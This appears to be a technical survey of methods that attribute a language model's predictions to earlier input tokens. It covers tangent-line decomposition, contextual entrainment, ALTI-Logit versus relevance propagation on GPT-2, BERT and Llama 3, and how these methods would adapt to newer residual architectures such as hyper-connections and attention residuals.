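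The residual connection adds $x_{i,k}$ to $a_{i,k}$, and a second normalization turns the sum into $n'_{i,k}$. The feed-forward network comes next, and its activation function *g* is not linear. Oh and Schuler replace *g* with its tangent line at the value *z* that the neuron actually received:

$$g(z) = g'(z)\,z + \big[g(z) - g'(z)\,z\big].$$

The slope $g'(z)$ multiplies every token's part of *z*, and the intercept in square brackets goes to the bias vector. Token *k*'s part of the feed-forward output is therefore

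$$f_{i,k} = \big(g'(z_i)\odot (n'_{i,k}W_1)\big)\,W_2,$$

where $z_i$ holds the inputs to all the neurons. Adding $f_{i,k}$ to the residual stream completes the layer. After the last layer, the final normalization and the output matrix turn each part into a vector of logits, $\ell_{i,k}$, with one score for every token in the vocabulary.

A single run gives the contribution of every token to every later prediction, but it takes far more computation than an ordinary run. A text of 2,048 tokens has about 2.1 million pairs of positions and earlier tokens, and each pair needs its own vector in every layer.

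### The importance score

To score token *k*, Oh and Schuler subtract its logit vector from the full logits $\ell_i$ and calculate the probabilities again:

$$P_{-k} = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell_i - \ell_{i,k}), \qquad \Delta\mathrm{LP}_k = \log_2 P(w) - \log_2 P_{-k}(w).$$

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. A score of 1 means that the subtraction halves the probability of the next token *w*, and a negative score means that the subtraction raises it.

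For example, suppose that the only possible continuations are "groom", with a logit of 3, and "cake", with a logit of 2. "Groom" then has a probability of 73%. If "wedding" contributes 2 to the logit of "groom" and nothing to that of "cake", subtracting its vector leaves logits of 1 and 2. The probability of "groom" falls to 27%, which gives "wedding" a score of 1.44. If "wedding" instead contributes 2 to both logits, its score is zero. The score is like a contrastive explanation, except that it compares the target with the whole vocabulary instead of a single foil.

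Oh and Schuler also score words and phrases made up of several tokens. For a context word, they subtract the vectors of all its tokens at once. For a predicted phrase, they add the scores for its successive tokens, because the log probability of a phrase is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. But the scores of different context tokens need not add up to the total effect of the context, because softmax is not linear.

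The split is exact because the tangent line touches the curve at the neuron's actual input, so the parts add up to the true logits. The subtraction that gives $P_{-k}$ keeps the attention weights, standard deviations and slopes from the run that included token *k*. A new run without the token would change them, so $P_{-k}$ isn't the model's prediction for a text without it.

Like ALTI-Logit, the score therefore doesn't capture how a token can redirect attention, as the second "John" does in the sentence about Mary and John. Oh and Schuler call the subtraction an ablation of the token's contribution, but did not compare their scores with the model's output when run without the token.

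### Different splits with the same sum

Suppose a neuron with the GELU activation receives 2 from token A and −1 from token B, so its total input is 1 and its output is 0.841. The tangent line at 1 has a slope of 1.083, while integrated gradients multiply both inputs by 0.841.

| | Token A | Token B | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent line | 2.17 | −1.08 | −0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.68 | −0.84 | 0 |
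| Change in output if the token's input is removed | 1.00 | −1.11 | |

The first two rows each add up to 0.841, apart from rounding. The tangent split uses the neuron's sensitivity to small changes around its actual input, while integrated gradients average that sensitivity along a path from zero. Neither gives the effect of removing A, which is 1.00. Subtracting A's share under the tangent split from 0.841 would leave −1.33, but a GELU neuron's output can't go below about −0.17.

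The difference between these two rules doesn't affect Oh and Schuler's results because OPT uses the ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its tangent has a slope of 1 or 0 and no intercept, so the two rules agree. They would give different results for GPT-2. The treatment of offsets does affect OPT. Ferrando and colleagues divide each head's offset among the tokens it attends to, whereas Oh and Schuler put it in the bias vector.

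The total can also be a probability instead of a logit. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting false statements in generated text, calculates the next token's probability from the residual stream before and after each component and credits the component with the change. These changes always add up to the final probability, but their sizes depend on the order of the components. With two possible tokens, a component that raises one token's lead from 0 to 2 logits increases its probability from 50% to 88%, while a later component that raises the lead from 4 to 6 logits adds less than two percentage points.

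### Which earlier words OPT relies on

Oh and Schuler applied their method to the 125-million-parameter version of OPT. They used English sentences with linguistic annotations: 9,603 from CoNLL-2012, which includes news, telephone conversations, weblogs and the Bible, and 1,700 from the *Wall Street Journal*.

They first checked whether the score merely repeats older measures. Across 163 million token pairs in CoNLL-2012 and 26 million in the *Journal*, it correlated only weakly with each layer's average attention weights and with the size of the gradients. The correlation was stronger for gradients than for attention weights. Among the attention weights, it was strongest for those in the first layer, probably because the vectors there have not yet mixed.

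A weak correlation shows that the score measures something different, not necessarily something better. Oh and Schuler point out that gradients approach zero when the model is almost certain of the next token, which makes every context token look unimportant. Their own score can have the same problem. If a word leads its only competitor by 10 logits, subtracting the contribution of a token that supplies 3 of them changes the log probability by only about 0.001.

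Oh and Schuler next looked for properties that make an earlier word important. For each predicted word in CoNLL-2012, they took the context word with the highest score, which gave 162,882 pairs. They then fitted regressions to predict that score, starting with the number of preceding words, the distance between the two words and the log probability of the predicted word. At each step they added the property that improved the fit most.

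Two of the properties measure collocation, the tendency of words to occur together, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. A PMI of 3 means they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance. One measure counts adjacent pairs of words and the other counts pairs in the same document, both in a large collection of news text. The remaining properties are whether the words are grammatically linked (a syntactic dependency) and whether they belong to phrases that refer to the same thing (coreference). The table gives the gain in fit as the increase in log likelihood.

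| Property | Gain on its own | Gain when added in this order | Final coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI of adjacent words | 6,151 | 6,151 | 1.220 |
| PMI within documents | 5,076 | 3,195 | 1.286 |
| Syntactic dependency | 3,860 | 1,982 | 1.055 |
| Coreference | 239 | 26 | 0.123 |

Every gain is significant (*p* < 0.001), and the coefficients are per standard deviation of each property. Oh and Schuler conclude that the model relies mainly on collocation (pairs such as "wedding" and "groom") and less on grammar and coreference. The order is clear, but the gap between collocation and grammar is not large. Collocation accounts for about half of the gain that syntactic dependency gives on its own, but dependency still has a final coefficient close to those for PMI. Coreference may look weak partly because few pairs have it, which limits how much of the overall variation it can explain.

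The regression also includes only the top-scoring word for each prediction, so it shows more about what makes a top score high than about why that word outranked the others. This selection affects the coefficient for distance, which is positive (1.126). A distant word enters the data only if it outscores every nearer word, so the coefficient does not mean that distant words generally matter more.

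In the last experiment, Oh and Schuler did the reverse and used the scores to find grammatically linked words. If a word in the *Wall Street Journal* text had *n* links to earlier words in its sentence, they picked the *n* earlier words with the highest scores and counted how many were actually linked to it.

| Relation | Correct | Random choice | Mean PMI of adjacent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | 82.6% | 36.0% | 4.36 |
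| Parts of a compound | 80.4% | 39.6% | 4.97 |
| Verb and direct object | 70.4% | 22.0% | 0.91 |
| Subject and verb | 61.2% | 39.8% | 1.38 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 53.8% | 26.1% | −0.41 |
| Oblique noun (as in "sat on a chair") | 52.5% | 24.3% | −0.68 |
| Case marker, such as a preposition | 52.4% | 28.0% | −0.29 |
| Determiner and noun | 52.0% | 36.5% | 1.51 |
| All relations | 56.2% | 29.2% | 1.11 |

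Oh and Schuler attribute most of this pattern to collocation, because the two relations with the highest PMI also have the highest accuracy. They name direct objects as an exception, and the exception looks larger when we compare each result with random choice. Accuracy for direct objects is 48 percentage points above random choice, the largest gap in the table, while accuracy for determiners is only 16 points above it despite their higher PMI. Collocation therefore doesn't fully explain why the scores match the grammar.

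The coreference test checked whether the context word with the highest score for each phrase belonged to an earlier phrase referring to the same thing. It did in 38.2% of cases, compared with 28.7% for a simple rule that picks the most recent word with the same part of speech as the phrase's main word. For singular proper nouns, the score was right 61.2% of the time and the rule 23.2%. For personal pronouns, the rule did better, at 36.8% against 26.6%.

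Repetition explains much of the difference. Of the singular proper nouns, 68.8% repeat the main word of an earlier phrase that refers to the same thing, compared with 30.9% of personal pronouns. An earlier occurrence of a word contributes substantially to predicting it again. The low result for pronouns could mean that OPT predicts "she" without relying much on the woman's name. The name could also influence the prediction by redirecting attention, which the score cannot measure.

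### Any token in the prompt becomes more likely

Oh and Schuler found the effect of repetition without changing the text. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this effect directly by adding a token to the prompt and running the model again. In one example, they put the unrelated word "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes and measured the logit of "Promotion" as the answer. The table shows the averages for randomly chosen tokens across 15 types of factual question.

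| Model | Random token's logit, without and with the token in the prompt | Change in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | −1.72 → −0.28 | −0.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.50 → 7.39 | −2.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.41 → 7.32 | −1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.19 → 7.19 | −1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.66 → 7.00 | −0.95 |

Niu and colleagues call this effect contextual entrainment. The correct answer's logit fell in every model, so the random token's gain is not just part of a general rise in logits. The random token still rarely becomes the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, its average probability rose from 0.03% to 0.35%, while the correct answer's fell from 38% to 34%.

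Entrainment differs from the copying done by induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The random token gains even though nothing in the question repeats the text that preceded that token. The size of the gain also depends on meaning, with false statements having a stronger effect than true ones. A true statement on a related subject raises the logit of its own answer by 4.08 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it also raises the correct answer's logit by 0.75, perhaps because it clarifies what kind of answer the question needs.

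To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads. For questions about capital cities, turning off 36 heads almost eliminated the effect. A related statement normally raised the logit of the wrong capital from 8.75 to 12.99, but with these heads off, it rose only from 7.87 to 8.01. Performance on three other tasks that depend on the prompt, such as translation from examples, fell by at most about 3%. The exact set of heads is less certain, since five repeated searches found between 60 and 96 heads, and any two of these sets shared only 32–55% of their combined members.

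The effect of model size depends on what the prompt contains. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. The gain for a random token rose from 0.82 to 1.97 logits, while the gain for a false answer, such as "Munich" in a statement about Germany's capital, fell from 9.69 to 2.30. They found the same trends in Pythia. They suggest that larger models are better both at copying and at rejecting statements that conflict with their training, and that a random token contains no such statement. They did not test this explanation by examining the models' internals.

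In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) extended the measurement to whole sentences in 26 models from seven families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Putting a sentence in the prompt made the models more likely to respond with it, even if it was false or answered a different question. This effect was smaller in larger models, which agrees with Kukreja and colleagues' results for meaningful text. However, once a model has produced the first few words of the sentence, it can produce the rest by ordinary induction copying, so the sentence measure combines entrainment with induction copying.

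Liu and Chu also found a set of heads, 2–4% of the total, that contributes to entrainment across different types of question. Niu and colleagues had emphasized that the heads differ between types, though they saw some overlap.

### Exact splits for newer models

Llama, Qwen and Gemma have feed-forward networks that multiply two projections of their input, one of which acts as a gate for the other. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, makes such a model linear for a given text by freezing the gates along with the attention weights and normalization scales. The output vector *y* is then

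$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i,$$

with one matrix $J_i$ for each input embedding $x_i$. These models mostly have no learned offsets, so there is no bias vector. In models up to Qwen 3 14B, the sum matched the true output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), also applied the method to a compressed Llama 3.3 70B.

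An ordinary derivative would not give this result. For the GELU neuron above, multiplying the slope of 1.083 by the input of 1 gives 1.083 instead of 0.841. GELU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input, and holding this factor fixed gives the same split as integrated gradients.

Besides vectors like Oh and Schuler's, Golden provides matrices that show which features of each embedding affect the output. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect, and many of them correspond to words such as "bridge" and "most". But the matrices hold only for the exact input. Golden notes that they become extremely different for nearby inputs, so they can't be used to predict the output for a changed prompt. Computing them for eight tokens took about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B.

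Freezing a gate also means that tokens get no credit for their contributions to the gate. Suppose token A contributes 3 to the gate's input and nothing to the other projection, while token B contributes 2 to the other projection and nothing to the gate. With Llama's activation function, the output is 5.7, and the frozen gate assigns all of it to B, even though removing either token would reduce the output to zero.

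*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also carries one vector per token, but it divides each neuron's output among the tokens by applying softmax to their inputs. In the GELU example, A would get 0.80 and B 0.04, although B's input lowers the output. A third token that sent nothing to the neuron would still get about 0.10. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic and justify it by testing how well it ranks tokens.

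Hong and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of tokens from short factual prompts and reran Llama 2 7B Chat. The probability of the correct answer changed by 80.8% on average with the softmax rule, 64.8% when they shifted the inputs to make them nonnegative before dividing in proportion, and 59.4% with a plain linear division. All three rules give exact sums and treat attention identically, so an exact sum doesn't guarantee a good ranking. DePass also outperformed gradients and attention rollout in similar removal tests, but they did not compare it with ALTI-Logit or the tangent rule.

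Their scores for the prompt "The capital of France is" show why the choice of foil still matters. For the answer "Paris", "capital" contributes 8.94 logits and "France" 5.06. For "known", another plausible continuation, they contribute 6.00 and 1.80. Subtracting the scores for "known" from those for "Paris" shows that "France" contributes 3.26 logits to the preference for "Paris" and "capital" 2.94, so "France" now ranks first.

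Hong and colleagues also used the vectors to trace a signal inside the model back to the prompt. They placed a false statement before a factual question, which reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 60.6% to 3.3%. They trained a classifier to recognize misleading content in the model's vectors, and removing the tokens at the positions it flagged raised accuracy to 16.0%. When they instead traced the flagged signal to its sources and removed the same number of tokens there, accuracy rose to 59.2%. Removing the traced tokens also worked better in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (55.6% against 33.3%). On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, however, removing the flagged tokens worked better in both Qwen 2 models they tried.

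## ALTI-Logit and relevance propagation compared on GPT-2 and Llama 3

Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a logit among the input tokens by working backward through the network. On almost 29,000 Wikipedia sentences, ALTI-Logit was best at picking out a verb's subject in GPT-2, while an LRP version called AttnLRP was best in Llama 3. The reason is still unclear, but a ranking of earlier words from either method depends partly on the model family.

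### Adapting ALTI-Logit to Llama

Ferrando and colleagues had derived ALTI-Logit for GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. Two features of Llama required changes. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of its average squared coordinate) without subtracting the mean. Grouped-query attention gives each head its own attention weights but lets several heads share a value matrix, which saves memory. With both changes, token *j*'s transformed vector is

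$$T_i(x_j) = \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\; x_j L_j\, W_V^{g(h)}\, W_O^h, \qquad L_j = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(x_j)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma),$$

where $g(h)$ is the group that head *h* belongs to. Llama has no learned offsets here, so the terms that GPT-2 needs for them disappear. The distance-based coefficients and the rollout stay the same.

Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, because BERT's post-norm layers and masked prediction would have required a substantial redesign. ALTI-Logit requires the final vector to be a plain sum of everything the layers added. In BERT, a normalization follows every residual addition, so each layer's output passes through all the later normalizations before it reaches the logits.

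### How relevance propagation works

LRP dates from 2015 and was first used on image-recognition networks. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, adapted it to transformers after finding that attention heads and layer normalization made simple gradient-based explanations unreliable. The method starts with the number to explain, here the difference between two logits, and passes it back through the network one operation at a time. The amount that arrives at a neuron or coordinate is its relevance.

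1. At a matrix multiplication or an addition, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. Suppose a neuron's total is 4, made up of 6 from one input and −2 from another, and its relevance is 2. The inputs then receive 3 and −1.
2. At an activation function, the relevance of the output passes unchanged to the input.
3. At a normalization, LRP treats the standard deviation as a constant. Only linear operations remain, and the first rule covers those.
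4. In attention, an attention weight multiplies a value vector. LRP treats the weight as a constant and sends all the relevance to the value vector.

The third rule is needed because a tangent line, which works for activation functions, fails for normalization. Lengthening a vector slightly hardly changes its normalized version, so the tangent would assign almost all the relevance to a constant that belongs to no input.

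Freezing these quantities makes GPT-2 linear in its input embeddings, and LRP then gives each token its exact share of the logit difference. The second rule in effect multiplies every token's part of a neuron's input by $g(s)/s$, the factor Kobayashi and colleagues obtained from integrated gradients. LRP therefore amounts to an exact split like Oh and Schuler's, with a different rule for the activation. It needs only one forward and one backward pass per prediction, regardless of text length. As in the other splits, part of the total goes to learned offsets rather than to tokens.

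### Sending relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, changed the fourth rule so that the attention weights also receive relevance. When two numbers are multiplied, each gets half of the product's relevance. The half that goes to the attention weights then has to pass through softmax, which produced them from raw scores. If $z_j$ is the score for token *j*, $\alpha_j$ its weight and $R$ the relevance, the rule is

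$$R_{z_j} = z_j\Big(R_{\alpha_j} - \alpha_j \sum_k R_{\alpha_k}\Big).$$

Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 5 and the second has none, the first score receives 1.19 and the second receives 0. The remaining 3.81 goes to a constant. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by noting that when all the scores are zero, softmax still gives every token an equal weight, so part of its output doesn't come from the input.

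Each score is the product of a query vector, from the position that attends, and a key vector, from the position it attends to. AttnLRP assigns half of the score's relevance to each vector, then propagates it down to the tokens that shaped that vector. In principle, AttnLRP can therefore credit the second "John" in the sentence about Mary and John for turning attention away from the first.

| Method | Attention weights | Standard deviations | Feed-forward networks |
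|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Frozen | Frozen | Not traced to earlier tokens |
| LRP | Frozen | Frozen | Traced |
| AttnLRP | Receive relevance | Frozen | Traced |

Under the equal split, relevance scores can depend on the order in which a program multiplies numbers, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this drawback with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 and 3 first, the 4 receives a relevance of 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 receives 12. Setting any one of the three numbers to zero lowers the result by 24. Scores that add up to 24 can't match all three effects, so any method with such scores has this mismatch, not just AttnLRP.

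You et al. also tested the two versions on BERT, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They blocked attention to one token at a time and compared the change in the output with that token's relevance. On single sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for LRP with frozen attention weights and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing the weights helped most in the middle and later layers. This result is useful for all frozen measures because it shows that an account that includes the attention weights can agree less well with an intervention than one that ignores them.

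### A benchmark of natural sentences

Arras and colleagues started with 29,985 Wikipedia sentences that earlier researchers had collected to test subject-verb agreement. Each sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and its verb, as in "the paintings in the museum are". They used an automatic parser to find the subject and removed sentences in which it found no ordinary subject or the verb was unsuitable. That left 28,786 sentences, 67% of them with a plural verb. For each model, they also removed the few sentences whose verb was split by the tokenizer, leaving 28,602 for GPT-2 and 28,629 for Llama 3.

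The decoders received only the text before the verb, usually fewer than a dozen tokens, while BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked. The methods explained the difference between the logit of the verb form that the model preferred and the logit of the other form, such as "are" and "is". The scores include only sentences in which the model preferred the correct form, which the decoders did 92–96% of the time.

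Arras and colleagues used four metrics. The first checks whether the subject is among the two highest-ranked tokens, and the second is the mean reciprocal rank that Ferrando and colleagues used. The third is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject. The fourth counts a subject token as correct if its relevance is positive, and any other token as correct if its relevance is zero or negative. Random scores reach 0.50 on the fourth metric, and all three decomposition methods do worse on every model. A method can hardly be expected to give no positive relevance to any other word in the sentence, so this metric is of little use here.

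The table gives the mean reciprocal rank. The two gradient baselines are the same kind that Ferrando and colleagues used in their tests, and the random scores are averages over ten runs.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
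| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit leads AttnLRP by 0.17 and 0.19 in the two GPT-2 models and trails it by 0.19 and 0.21 in the two Llama models. AttnLRP also leads in Llama 3 on the share of relevance and on the top two tokens. It is less clear which method is best in GPT-2, because LRP puts a slightly larger share of its positive relevance on the subject than ALTI-Logit does (0.367 against 0.342 in GPT-2 Small). The plain gradient does well on BERT but is close to random on Llama 3.

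### The labeling error in the earlier test

Ferrando and colleagues used sentences from the same source for their four agreement sets, but they took the first subject in each sentence as the evidence. In "the report says that the paintings in the museum are", they would mark "report", although the verb agrees with "paintings". A method that correctly ranked "paintings" first would lose points. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 Small in the original study and 0.81 with the right subjects, and Arras and colleagues attribute the difference to this error.

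The correction strengthens the case for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 but weakens some of the finer comparisons in the original study. The mistakes probably affected the long-distance sets most, because longer sentences are more likely to contain several clauses. Those sets supplied much of the evidence that tracking the mixing helps when the subject is far away. Arras and colleagues did not include the simpler Logit method, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap between Logit and ALTI-Logit would remain after the correction.

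### Why the ranking might reverse

Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand the reversal, since most components of these models are similar. Any explanation is conjecture for now, although the scores rule out the simplest ones, including model size. GPT-2 XL has more parameters than Llama-3.2-1B, yet its results follow the same pattern as GPT-2 Small's.

Llama 3 may rely more than GPT-2 on its feed-forward networks, which ALTI-Logit does not trace. If so, LRP should beat ALTI-Logit on Llama, because it does trace them. It does on the 3B model but not on the 1B model, and AttnLRP outscores LRP on both. The networks' contribution may matter, but tracing it is clearly not enough.

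The gate in Llama's feed-forward networks is a more promising candidate. Sending all of a product's relevance to one factor ignores tokens' effects on the other. In the earlier example of a gated neuron with an output of 5.7, an equal split would give the token that opens the gate 2.86 instead of nothing. Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP's advantage over LRP in locating the answer to a question was much larger in Mixtral 8x7B (0.96 against 0.50) than in Flan-T5-XL (0.94 against 0.91). They link this to Mixtral's gated networks and to the softmax that selects among its expert networks. But AttnLRP also beats LRP by 0.06–0.07 in BERT, which has no gates.

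GPT-2 thus differs from both BERT and Llama 3, and a good explanation would have to involve something those two share and GPT-2 doesn't. The special token at the start of the input may explain the difference, since BERT and Llama 3 receive one and GPT-2 apparently did not, and ALTI-Logit gave Llama 3's a high score in sample sentences. Running GPT-2 with such a token and Llama 3 without it would be an easy test. *Revisiting LRP* shows that existing LRP methods lose relevance by overlooking position encoding, but position encoding doesn't group the models this way, because BERT and GPT-2 both add a position vector to each embedding, while Llama 3 rotates its queries and keys.

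### What agreement can establish

Subject-verb agreement is a fairly strict test of whether a method can find a distant word among distractors, because the subject determines the verb's form and the nouns between them differ from the subject in number. A method that scores near random on this test, such as the gradient on Llama 3, is a poor choice for tracing this kind of dependency.

A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can choose the right verb without using the subject. A model that favored plural verbs would be right on two-thirds of these sentences. The parser also makes some mistakes. The test doesn't cover facts, names or the topic of a passage, and the earlier results on GPT-2 show that the best method can change with the grammatical rule.

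Removal tests provide a partial check. Achtibat and colleagues replaced input tokens of Llama 2 7B in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence, where a higher score is better. On next-word prediction in Wikipedia, AttnLRP scored 10.93, LRP 7.85 and rollout of plain attention weights −3.49. On film reviews, they scored 2.50, 1.72 and −0.64. Rollout did worse than a random order on both. On Llama models, AttnLRP did better in both the removal and grammar tests.

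On BERT, the two kinds of test rank the two methods differently. AttnLRP matches the grammar better, whereas LRP with frozen weights agrees better with the removals by You and colleagues. The tests also use different tasks (grammatical agreement and sentiment), so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the kind of test or the kind of task.

### Normalizing what each layer adds

Llama 3 keeps GPT-2's pre-norm layout and single residual stream. Several later models change that layout, and a measure that omits the change will give wrong numbers. The smallest change is to normalize the output of attention as well, before adding it to the stream:

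$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Norm}_{\mathrm{out}}(a_i), \qquad a_i = \mathrm{ATTN}\big(\mathrm{Norm}_{\mathrm{in}}(x_1),\dots,\mathrm{Norm}_{\mathrm{in}}(x_i)\big).$$

*Peri-LN* (2025) analyzes this arrangement and names Google's Gemma 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 as examples. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) adds Gemma 3. OLMo 2 differs slightly in that it normalizes only the output, according to *LayerRoPE* (2026).

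To adapt the split, we divide each transformed vector by the root mean square of the whole attention output and multiply by the learned weights:

$$T^{\mathrm{out}}_i(x_j) = \frac{T_i(x_j)}{\mathrm{rms}(a_i)} \odot \gamma_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

The raw residual vector does not go through this step, so the division doesn't cancel out of the mixing ratio as it does in BERT. If the residual vector has length 20 and attention adds only context, with length 2, the ratio is 2/22, or 9%. If the output normalization makes the attention output five times longer, the ratio becomes 10/30, or 33%.

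Output normalization also changes what a low ratio can mean. Kobayashi and colleagues explained BERT's low ratio partly by value and output matrices that shorten vectors. With output normalization, the length of the update depends mainly on $\gamma_{\mathrm{out}}$, even if the matrices shorten vectors. When context vectors largely cancel, the normalization lengthens what is left. The learned weights can also lengthen updates as the residual stream grows. *LayerRoPE* finds that the weights on the feed-forward outputs grow almost steadily with depth in Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B.

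### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance introduced in *Hyper-Connections* (2024), replace the single stream with several parallel ones. Unrestricted mixing between the streams made training unstable, so Xie and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, restricted it. DeepSeek's largest V4 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, uses the restricted version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update for each sublayer as

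$$u_l = A_l X_l, \qquad X_{l+1} = C_l\,\mathcal{F}_l(u_l) + B_l X_l.$$

$X_l$ is a table with one row per stream. $A_l$ combines the streams into one vector $u_l$, which is the input to the sublayer $\mathcal{F}_l$. $C_l$ distributes the sublayer's output among the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the existing streams. The entries of $B_l$ are nonnegative and each of its rows and columns sums to 1, so this mixing cannot increase the overall norm of the table.

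All of this happens separately at each position, so $B_l$ moves no information between tokens. A token-by-token split can therefore keep a table instead of a vector for each input token, and apply the same $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ to each table. But the model computes these three from the current streams, which already contain context. The measure has to hold them fixed, so it misses any influence a token has by changing how the streams combine.

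The mixing ratio also needs a new definition of length. Suppose two streams hold $(8, 0)$ and $(0, 6)$, all from the token itself, so the table has an overall length of 10. If $B_l$ averages the streams, both become $(4, 3)$ and the overall length falls to 7.1. Attention then writes a context vector of length 3 to each stream, for an overall length of 4.2. The ratio is 4.2/(4.2 + 7.1), or 37%. If we ignored $B_l$ and used the old length of 10, we would get 30%. A ratio for the whole table may still not describe what the next sublayer receives, because $A_{l+1}$ can draw mostly on one stream. It would be safer to report the ratio in that combined vector as well. A variant in *GHC* (2026) leaves the old streams unmixed, so their length doesn't need correcting for $B_l$, but the next sublayer can still draw mostly on one stream.

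### Attention over earlier layers

The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI took another route. To stop the growing stream from diluting each layer's contribution, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the fixed residual sum with a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier outputs at the same position:

$$u_l = \sum_{m=0}^{l-1} w_{l,m}\, v_m, \qquad \sum_m w_{l,m} = 1.$$

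The vector $u_l$ is the input to sublayer *l*, $v_0$ is the embedding, and the other $v_m$ are the outputs of earlier sublayers. A softmax over depth produces the weights $w_{l,m}$ separately for each token. Large models use a version that needs fewer resources, which adds up outputs as usual within each block of layers and takes the weighted average over blocks. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the use of this version in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in July 2026. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the same design with four transformer layers per block.

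In the full version, attention no longer updates an existing vector, so there is no residual term to put in the ratio's denominator. Later sublayers weight attention's output as a separate item, so how much context it supplies depends on which sublayer receives it. Suppose the embedding has length 10 and the first attention output, which is all context, has length 3. A sublayer that weights each by 0.5 receives vectors of length 5 and 1.5, a ratio of 23%, the same as with an ordinary residual connection. A sublayer that weights the embedding by 0.1 and the attention output by 0.9 receives lengths of 1 and 2.7, a ratio of 73%.

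The ratio should therefore be computed at each sublayer's input, with the depth weights frozen. Rollout must also change, because multiplying one matrix per layer works only if each layer receives everything through the layer just before it. Here, rollout must add up the shares from all earlier outputs. ALTI-Logit's first step needs a similar correction, because an output's direct effect on the logits depends on its weight in the final average.

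LRP may be easier to carry over, because its rules apply to basic operations rather than whole layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that standard software records during a forward pass, without new code for each architecture. Someone still has to decide whether relevance should pass through the depth weights or the stream-mixing matrices. Results on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 already conflict on whether it should pass through ordinary attention weights.

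Interventions avoid the choice, as in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which removes streams from a running model and then restores them under controlled conditions. It notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not extend naturally to several. In its experiments, some streams duplicated one another while others played unequal or complementary roles. The release includes a trained model with restricted hyper-connections, on which other researchers can test a token-level measure.

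## What larger models take from a prompt: information routes and translation

Researchers have applied ALTI's contributions to models with about seven billion parameters, to trace single predictions and to measure what a model uses when it translates. In Llama 2 7B, many of the most important attention heads perform routine functions, such as passing on the previous token. In translation prompts, earlier worked examples contribute more than later ones, but this may partly come from multiplying contributions through the layers.

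### Turning contributions into a graph

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) represent a run of the model as a graph. Each position has two nodes per layer, one for the residual stream after attention and one for the stream after the feed-forward network. The edges into a node represent the vectors that add up to it. Each edge's weight is its vector's ALTI coefficient, which is larger the closer the vector is to the sum.

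The node after the feed-forward network has only two incoming edges, one for the network's output and one for the stream that bypasses it. The node after attention has many more, because each head brings a separate vector from each token. If $z^h_{i,j}$ is the vector that head *h* brings from position *j* to position *i*, $x_i$ the residual vector and $c$ the ALTI coefficient, the weights are

$$e_{i,j} = \sum_h c(z^h_{i,j}) \quad (j<i), \qquad e_{i,i} = c(x_i) + \sum_h c(z^h_{i,i}).$$

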